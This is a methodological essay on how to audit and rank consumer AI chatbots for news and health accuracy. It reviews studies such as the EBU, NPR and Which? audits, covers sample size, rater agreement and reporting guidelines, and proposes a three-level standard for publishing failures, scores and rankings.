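Grok's lead over Gemini was 0.24 points. If the difference between their scores varied across topics with a standard deviation of 0.7, the 95% interval would run from −0.02 to 0.50, and reliably detecting a lead of that size would take about 67 topics. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval would exclude zero, but the lead would not be statistically significant after correcting for the 28 possible pairs of chatbots. Grok's lead of 0.96 over Meta AI is much more certain, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.22 even if the standard deviation is 0.7. Grok and Gemini were probably both better than DeepSeek and Meta AI on these topics, but the order of the top two is unknown.

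Dragomir and colleagues argue that the differences between chatbots are not just statistical artefacts, because the experts' notes on individual topics describe richer and more recent detail from Grok and Gemini. The notes help explain the scores, but they aren't independent evidence, since the same experts produced both. The experts also entered the prompts themselves, so they probably knew which chatbot they were rating.

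### Are some countries better served, or more leniently rated?

The study also compares countries. The UK, Spain, Brazil, Canada and Egypt averaged above 4.10 overall, while Indonesia, Argentina and Mexico were at or just below 3.88. Dragomir and colleagues link the differences to how much material about each country is available, especially in English, and warn that chatbots may reinforce existing inequalities in information.

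Stricter experts would produce the same pattern. The evaluators had regional or thematic expertise, and the published description doesn't mention anyone rating a shared set of answers from several countries. Without that overlap, a model of rater severity can't distinguish a strict Argentine expert from worse answers about Argentina. If one expert marked all eight chatbots one point lower on one of a country's two topics, that country's average would fall by half a point, which is about the size of the gap between countries.

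The scores don't fit the explanation neatly either. Brazil and Egypt tied for the highest factuality score at 4.38, ahead of Canada and Japan. Spain scored well while Argentina and Mexico scored poorly, even though chatbots can draw on Spanish-language sources for all three.

The comparison between topic types has a similar problem. Social policy topics averaged 4.13, compared with 3.98 for historical memory and corruption. But the social policy group was small and included both of Romania's topics and the NHS, so a couple of lenient experts could account for the difference.

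Exchanging answers between countries would be fairly easy. Five of the 15 countries use Spanish, so experts in Spain and Argentina could swap some of the answers they score. The researchers also prompted the systems in English for every country, so one panel could rate English answers about all 15. That panel would know less about local politics but would apply the same standard throughout.

A test without human raters provides better evidence of a language gap. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the two-week test of BBC headlines that Stanford HAI summarised. The six chatbots averaged 79% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and 89% to 91% on questions from the other five services. Stricter raters in Hindi can't explain the gap because answers were scored against a key, although the Hindi questions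 may have been harder. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots also cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, which suggests a plausible cause.

### Other tests of news and consumer questions

With 2,100 questions, Suzgun and colleagues can distinguish between chatbots that a small audit can't. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.6% and GPT-5 scored 85.0%, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Grok 4 was second with 95.0%, but its gap with Gemini is within sampling error. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, which the researchers acknowledge may have given it a slight advantage.

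Multiple-choice options made the task easier. On a smaller set of questions, the best systems' accuracy fell by 11% to 13% without them. When the researchers inserted a false detail into the questions, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%. The chatbot that was best at noticing false details ranked second in accuracy on those questions, so even here the ranking depended on the measure.

Public broadcaster NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) focused on false premises. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread, wrote one neutral and one leading question about each, and asked six chatbots all 30 questions in July 2026. A response counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the beginning, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

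The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. NPR also found that complete failures were less common for chatbots than for search engines, even though a page of search results passed if just one relevant link avoided repeating the falsehood. Comparing groups of products is more reliable than ranking six chatbots on 15 stories, although the results for both groups still depend on the choice of stories.

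The comparison of AI summaries in search engines is weaker. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Microsoft's Bing for fewer than half. NPR reports that most of Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claims. If that meant eight failures out of 14, the interval would run from 33% to 79%. Google and Bing also answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison isn't fully paired. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context. Such responses are hard to grade. One of Meta AI's answers, for example, presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers as a French magazine's report, then mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR counted such answers as failures, but a more lenient auditor might have given partial credit.

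The Which? test had the same problem with missing summaries. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes 40 questions on money, law, health and consumer rights that Which? put to six AI tools in September 2025. Perplexity came first, Meta AI last and ChatGPT second to last. Google's AI Overviews appeared for only 28 questions, yet Which? gave them an overall score slightly above Gemini's. If Google tends to withhold overviews on difficult questions, that score is too high. On the questions both answered, Which? found overviews better on law and health, and Gemini better on money and consumer rights. Those 28 questions average seven per subject, too few to establish either pattern.

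The table sets these rankings side by side.

| Test | Questions or topics | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, any significant issue | 30 | Perplexity | Gemini |
| EBU, factual accuracy | 30 | Gemini | ChatGPT |
| Dragomir and colleagues | 30 | Grok | Meta AI |
| Laughlin | 40 | Perplexity | Meta AI |
| Suzgun and colleagues | 2,100 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o mini |

Meta AI came last in both of the expert audits that included it, which used different raters and questions. This is some evidence that it was weaker than the other chatbots in 2025, but less than it seems, because even if all the chatbots were equally good, one of them would come last in both audits about 10% of the time.

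### Should auditors name the chatbots?

NewsGuard usually avoids this problem by publishing only combined results. In its June 2025 audit, NewsGuard (2025) collected 330 responses from 11 chatbots. It found false information in 94 of the responses and counted another 38 as failures because the chatbot gave no answer, for a failure rate of 40%. The company explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that all the major chatbots repeat false claims, and that naming a "worst offender" would distract from an industry-wide problem. It adds that it may start publishing individual scores.

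There is also a statistical reason, which NewsGuard doesn't give. With 30 responses per chatbot, a failure rate of 40% has a 95% confidence interval from 25% to 58%. It would be hard to rank 11 chatbots reliably with an audit of that size, and some would get bad headlines by chance.

Withholding every product's name hides differences that are large enough to be useful. If the broadcasters had published only the combined figure of 31% of answers with significant sourcing issues, readers wouldn't have learned that the rate was 72% for Gemini and 15% for Perplexity, and Google would have had less reason to fix the problem. It makes more sense to name products where the evidence separates them and leave the rest unranked.

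NewsGuard also warns that repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different results, which it attributes to changes in the chatbots rather than flaws in the audit. It may be right, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the difference.

### The publishers' stake and their expertise

Public broadcasters have a stake in the results of these audits. In its report, the EBU asks for more control over how assistants use publishers' content and urges regulators to consider how easily people can find public broadcasters' journalism. Radiodays Europe's *Facts In, Facts Out* describes a conference session that presented the ranking together with a campaign for AI companies to get publishers' consent and pay for their work. In July 2026, more than a year after the broadcasters collected the answers, the 45% figure appeared in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance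 frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covered the EBU's call for enforceable rules. Its readers could easily assume the figure describes current products.

This interest is more likely to affect the overall level of criticism than the ranking of the assistants. A journalist who wants assistants to look unreliable has no reason to prefer Perplexity to Gemini, especially with the names removed. One exception is CBC/Radio-Canada, one of several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. Its two services supplied about 60 of ChatGPT's 678 answers. If their journalists had wrongly flagged an extra 10% of those answers, ChatGPT's overall rate would have risen by less than one percentage point.

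The broadcasters' influence is clearer in the choice of criteria. One criterion asks whether an assistant added opinions to the broadcaster's own content, which matters greatly to an organisation with a duty of impartiality. ARD objected when Gemini wrote, in an answer attributed to ARD's news programme, that slowing climate change requires drastic, rapid emissions cuts, though a climate scientist might have accepted that sentence. The Dutch broadcaster NOS objected to the word "positive" in a description of steps against climate change. These are reasonable standards for a public broadcaster, but many readers would not consider such wording a serious fault.

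On other criteria, the same journalists are probably the best raters available. When Perplexity invented quotations about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, the BBC could compare them with its own reports. Czech Radio noticed that Perplexity had described surrogacy as illegal in Czechia, when the law neither permits nor forbids it. A journalist's employer has little influence on their judgement of whether a quotation matches the original, and anyone who doubts that judgement can check it.

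The NPR test is some evidence that publishers don't just report findings that suit them. NPR was one of the 22 broadcasters in the EBU study, and it also loses readers when people get their news from a chatbot. It still reported that chatbots did "surprisingly well" and failed less often than traditional search. The EBU also reported that the BBC's figures had improved, even though this weakened the EBU's case.

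Outside raters could measure how much the broadcasters' interest affects the more subjective criteria. Having fact-checkers or journalism lecturers with no connection to the broadcasters re-rate 200 of the 2,709 answers would add about 7% to the rating work. If their ratings differed widely from the broadcasters' on context or opinion but agreed closely on quotations, that would suggest the broadcasters had applied their own editorial standards rather than misread the answers.

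## Minimum standards for publishing a comparison

Medical journals have several checklists for studies of AI chatbots, and government institutes have begun to write guidance for outside evaluators. Most of this guidance covers how to describe a test rather than what to conclude from it, so a team can follow all of it and still publish a ranking that its data don't support.

### What existing guidance covers

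Several of the recent medical audits used CHART, a guideline with 12 items and 39 parts, published in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025). The collaborative surveyed 531 people to develop it, and a panel of 48 then settled the text. CHART requires authors to report each product's version, the date and city of their queries, every answer, how they determined the sample size, who evaluated the answers, and whether the evaluators knew which chatbot they were judging. It does not require them to report how often the evaluators agreed.

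*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) has items for reporting the agreement between assessors and the share of the data that more than one person labelled, but none for reporting how the researchers chose the number of questions.

MI-CLEAR-LLM is narrower, covering how researchers select, access and prompt a model. Its latest version (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025, *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*) includes the number of times researchers asked each question and how consistent the answers were. It does not cover human raters or sample size. Park and colleagues warn that a chat window labelled "gpt-4o" may be running any of several dated versions, which makes the date of access important. They also consider chat windows generally unsuitable for testing accuracy on standalone questions,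 and prefer the API. That is sensible for a study of models, but an audit of consumer products should test what consumers use, since Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT behaved differently in the chat window and through the API.

GRRAS is a 15-item guideline from 2011 for reporting studies of agreement in health research. Researchers who follow it state which population the raters represent, explain how they chose the numbers of raters and repeated ratings, and report agreement with its uncertainty (Gerke, Möller and colleagues, 2018, *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies*). *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* suggests additions to GRRAS and calls for a full description of how researchers build a test set, because choices such as selecting only high-quality cases can bias the results.

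The newest general standard is *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It recommends power analysis where possible, confidence intervals, several runs of each question and complete logs. However, it covers only automatically graded tests and leaves out expert assessment and the interpretation of results.

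| Guidance | Number of questions | Raters and agreement | Version and date | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHART | How authors chose it | Who rated and whether blind, but not agreement | Both | Any test of reproducibility |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Not covered | Qualifications, agreement and share rated twice | Both | Consistency of outputs |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Not covered | Not covered | Both, with access route | Number and reliability |
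| GRRAS | How authors chose it | Rater population, and agreement with its uncertainty | Not covered | Repeated ratings |
| International network | Power analysis where possible | Only for checking automated judges | Version, provider and settings | Several runs recommended |

None of the five sets conditions for publishing a ranking. Some advice for automated tests would harm a small audit. The international network suggests using 70% to 80% of a test's questions to tune prompts and settings, and the other 20% to 30% for the final result. That would leave a 40-question audit with 8 to 12 questions for its final result. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb. A team that asks questions the way ordinary users would doesn't need to tune its prompts.

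In May 2026, OpenAI published a playbook for outside evaluators, who test its own products. According to *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, evaluators should disclose the system they tested, its tools, the resources available, how they tried to get the system's best performance, and how they validated the results.

### How well researchers comply

A new medical checklist, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), came out in February, but many authors don't report the basic details that earlier checklists require. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, checked 246 radiology studies. Only 27.6% gave the exact model version, 35.8% the date of access and 22.8% the number of attempts at each question. Of 82 studies that compared three or more readers (human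 or model), only 15 adjusted their p-values for multiple comparisons.

Studies in higher-impact journals reported some items more often. Ko, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, reviewed 159 studies from the top tenth of clinical journals. Of these, 96.9% reported the model version, 50.9% the query date and 49.1% the exact prompts. The large difference on versions may come from different definitions, since Suh and colleagues looked for an exact version and Ko and colleagues may have accepted "GPT-4". The reviewers' kappa was 0.69, so even deciding whether a paper reports an item takes some judgement.

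Suh and colleagues found no improvement in reporting after TRIPOD-LLM was released in July 2024, and the share of studies with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. But their review ends in December 2024, and researchers probably wrote many of the later papers before the guideline appeared. There is little more recent evidence. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a 2026 review, covers eight studies, of which one cited a guideline for language-model research and none gave its full prompts. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* reports similar omissions among 23 studies of kidney medicine.

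The two large reviews didn't check whether authors justified the number of questions or reported agreement between human raters, the details that matter most for a ranking.

### A proposed standard in three levels

The standard in the next table is this reference's proposal, and no journal or institute has adopted it. Stronger claims have to meet more requirements. A score has to meet its own requirements and those for a list of failures, and a ranking has to meet all of them.

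| Claim | Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| List of failures | Prompt and answer | Full text of both for every failure |
| | Date | Day, time and time zone of each answer |
| | Product version | Name on display, tier, interface and settings |
| Score | Item population | Written definition, dated before the first answer |
| | Interval | 95%, beside the score wherever it appears, from at least 15 independent items |
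| | Agreement | Two independent ratings for a random quarter of answers, and for at least 100; 80% agreement overall and 50% on failures |
| Ranking | Minimum detectable difference | At most 10 points for one comparison with 80% power, on record before the first answer |
| | Paired analysis | Counts for every pair, with Holm's correction |
| | Rank intervals | 95%; a product gets a single place only if its interval contains no other |
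| | Results by criterion | All published, and the same leader whichever criterion the team leaves out |
| | Repeat check | 40 questions in the last 14 days before publication, with fewer than 11 changed marks per product |

**A list of failures** should include enough detail for other people to check each claim. When OpenAI and Google disputed Full Fact's results, the argument was about which model and interface the charity had tested, and a complete record settles that kind of question. The team should also state how many questions it asked and how it chose them, because nine failures on 40 typical questions mean something very different from nine on 4,000 questions designed to cause failures. It shouldn't publish a failure rate unless it also meets the requirements for a score.

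A score needs a defined population of questions because readers will apply it to questions outside the test. "Questions that adults in England ask about prescription medicines" is specific enough to exclude a question about a child's vaccine. The team writes the definition before testing so that it can't change which questions count after seeing which ones a product failed. It scores adversarial questions separately.

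The minimum of 15 independent items is the one in Arawjo's software and is deliberately low. A product that passes 11 of 15 has a Wilson interval from 48% to 89%, which shows readers how imprecise the score is. Related questions, such as four about the same patient, count as one item towards the minimum.

The threshold of 100 double-rated answers makes the agreement figure reasonably precise. If two specialists agree on 85% of 100 answers, the interval runs from 77% to 91%, compared with 71% to 93% for 40 answers.

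Agreement needs two thresholds, one overall and one for failures, because a high pass rate can hide disagreement about failures. In the earlier example with mostly good answers, the two experts had 85% agreement overall and 40% on failures, so they would meet the first threshold but miss the second. A team that misses either threshold can publish each expert's scores without averaging them.

Teams have to plan the double rating before collecting data. Gerke and colleagues describe a student who asked them for help after three raters had assessed 2,625 spots on blood vessels from only three patients. The data didn't suit the planned analysis, and as far as Gerke and colleagues know, the agreement results were never published.

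Before ranking products, a team needs to set a minimum detectable difference, because otherwise it can present any gap as a finding. With a gap of ten points, someone who asks each product ten questions will get about one more bad answer from the worse product, which many users would notice. If two products get different marks on 30% of questions, detecting that gap in a single comparison takes 233 questions. With four products and a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons, 233 questions can detect a gap of about 12 points, and detecting ten points would take about 360.

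For each pair of products in the paired analysis, the team publishes how many questions only the first product passed and how many only the second passed. Four products make six pairs, so this adds just twelve numbers to the results. Nobody outside the team can run a paired test without these counts, which the EBU audit did not publish.

Rank intervals show when a product ranked second could also be first or fourth. The results by criterion show whether the order depends on how the team combined those results. Gemini was last overall in the EBU audit but first on factual accuracy, so under this standard the EBU would have published both results without an overall order.

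The repeat check and its limit of 11 changed marks come from the collection protocol described earlier. The protocol's 3% false-alarm rate is for one product. With four products, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 11%, so a team that sees 11 changes should repeat the questions before withdrawing anything.

Even a team that meets every requirement may find no clear order. If four products are equally good, the correct result is usually a rank interval of 1 to 4 for each.

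### What a compliant audit costs

An audit with 233 questions and four products produces 932 answers. Rating a quarter of them twice brings the total to 1,165 ratings, or about 194 hours at ten minutes each. The time needed for other tasks depends on how the team works. The table assumes twelve raters, 90 minutes of training for each, and half an hour to write and check each question.

| Work | Amount | Hours |
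|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 932 answers | 155 |
| Second ratings | 233 answers | 39 |
| New answers in the repeat check | 160 answers | 27 |
| Training | 12 raters | 18 |
| Writing and checking questions | 233 questions | 117 |

The total is about 355 hours, or $35,500 at $100 an hour. The team saves money by combining the repeat check with the second ratings. It includes the 40 repeated questions in the double-rated quarter, and the second specialist marks the old and new answers together without knowing which are which. But the team then learns how well its specialists agree only near the end, so it should test its criteria in a pilot.

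Comparing two products instead of four halves the rating work, to about 583 ratings of 466 answers, which take 97 hours. Because there is only one comparison, the team also needs no correction for multiple testing and can detect the ten-point difference. This may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to replace its current assistant.

### What a team with 40 questions can publish

The team in the invented audit can publish every failure it found. It can also publish the four scores with their intervals if a second specialist rates the 100 answers to 25 of the questions. Those extra ratings bring the total to 260, or about 43 hours of work.

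The team can't publish the ranking A, B, C, D. If two products differ on 30% of questions, the smallest gap a 40-question audit can detect is about 29 points after correcting for six comparisons, and A led D by 20. The team can list the products alphabetically with their intervals and state that the test was too small to rank them. If one product had failed nearly every question, the paired analysis would have detected the difference, and the team could have reported it without ranking the others.

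Some recent medical audits already limit their claims in this way. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* put 61 questions to five chatbots and found unsafe or potentially misleading content from all five. It concludes that the results "do not establish stable model rankings". *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* likewise warns readers not to treat its results as permanent rankings.

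A comparison with high rater agreement still has to meet the other requirements. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, the audit on diabetic nerve pain, reports a kappa of 0.87 for safety, with an interval from 0.81 to 0.93. But the chatbots answered each of the 60 questions only once, so the audit doesn't show whether their answers would be the same a second time.

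### Questions for an editor or reviewer

An editor with ten minutes can ask the team:

1. What larger set of questions do these represent, and who chose them?
2. Which version, tier and interface did you test, on what dates, and have you checked the products again since?
3. How many questions remain if related ones count as one?
4. Could the raters tell which product wrote an answer, and how often did a second rater agree before any discussion?
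5. How many questions did only the first-placed product pass, and how many did only the second-placed one pass?
6. What difference did you plan to detect, and which dated document records it?
7. What other places could each product hold?
8. Does the leader change if you leave out one criterion?

The editor can also use the two numbers from the fifth question for a quick check. If the lead is smaller than twice the square root of their sum, chance could easily explain it. In the invented audit, A alone passed seven questions and B alone passed four. The square root of 11 is about 3.3, so A would need a lead of about seven, and it has three. For a ranking of four products, the multiplier is 2.6 instead of two. Even A's eight-answer lead over D is then too small, because only one of them passed on 14 questions, and 2.6 times the square root of 14 is 9.7.

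If the team can't answer the fifth question, the ranking shouldn't be in the headline.

### Objections

Under these standards, small organisations such as charities and law libraries may be unable to afford to publish rankings. This is a real drawback, because rankings attract readers and donors, and AI companies can pay for large audits more easily than their critics can. Small organisations could still publish dangerous answers, which need no ranking and are often the most useful findings. They could also pool their work: six groups that each wrote 40 questions and followed the same protocol would have 240 questions between them. Each group's raters would mark every product's answers to that group's questions, so differences in strictness between groups would cancel out when the products were compared.

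Deciding what to leave out is still difficult. The French AI institute advises evaluators with few resources to start with the decision that the results will inform, according to a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). That often leads to a smaller audit, since a clinic choosing between two products doesn't need to test eight.

Companies replace their models every few months, so results could come too late, but most of the delay in published audits comes from steps other than rating. The five-chatbot medical audit took 14 months to appear, while the twelve specialists in the cost example could finish their ratings in under 19 hours each. A team can also publish failures as soon as specialists confirm them and add the scores later. If a company replaces a product before the ranking is ready, the repeat check should often reveal the change, so the team could avoid recommending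 a product that no longer exists.

Reusing the questions makes the next round faster, but publishing the failed ones lets companies fix those particular answers. If the team retires only the failed questions, the remaining questions will be easier than the original set, and the next scores will be too high. The team should retire questions at random, including some that every product passed, and keep published questions out of later scores.

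The thresholds are partly arbitrary, which was the third objection. The ten-point target could as easily be nine, which would require 288 questions, or 11, which would require 192. Participants in a discussion that UK AISI summarised also asked how flexible report templates should be, given how much evaluations vary. Teams should therefore be free to depart from a threshold if they give their reason before collecting answers. A hospital worried about dangerous drug combinations might choose five points and write 940 questions, while a library comparing two search tools might accept 15 points and need only about 100.

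A default is still useful because it makes a team explain an unusual choice before it knows which product the choice would favour. But meeting the thresholds can't prove that an audit measured the right thing. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a 2026 audit of advice on mouth ulcers, similarly used the CHART checklist to make its reporting more transparent, not to validate its method.
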